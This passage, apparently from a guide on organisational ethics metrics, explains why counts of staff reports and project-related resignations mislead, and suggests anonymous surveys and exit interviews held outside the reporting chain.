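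The number of staff reports is the easiest figure to misread. If 20 reportable problems arise in a year and employees report 30% of them, there are six reports. If there are only two reports the next year, perhaps the number of problems has fallen to about seven, or perhaps there are still 20 and frightened employees now report only 10% of them. An anonymous survey that asks employees whether they saw a problem and whether they reported it can distinguish the two, as long as they believe it is anonymous. A new reporting channel should normally produce more reports at first, and a manager who treats that rise as a failure will discourage people from reporting.

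*Resignations over projects* have the same weakness, because a fall in their number does not necessarily mean that staff are more content. Fewer people seem to have left Google over the Pentagon contract than over Maven, but other jobs may have been harder to find, and many employees had not heard of the deal. An organisation learns more if someone outside the reporting chain asks each person who leaves whether a particular project influenced the decision. It also helps to count the people who asked to move to other work and those who turned down an assignment before it began.
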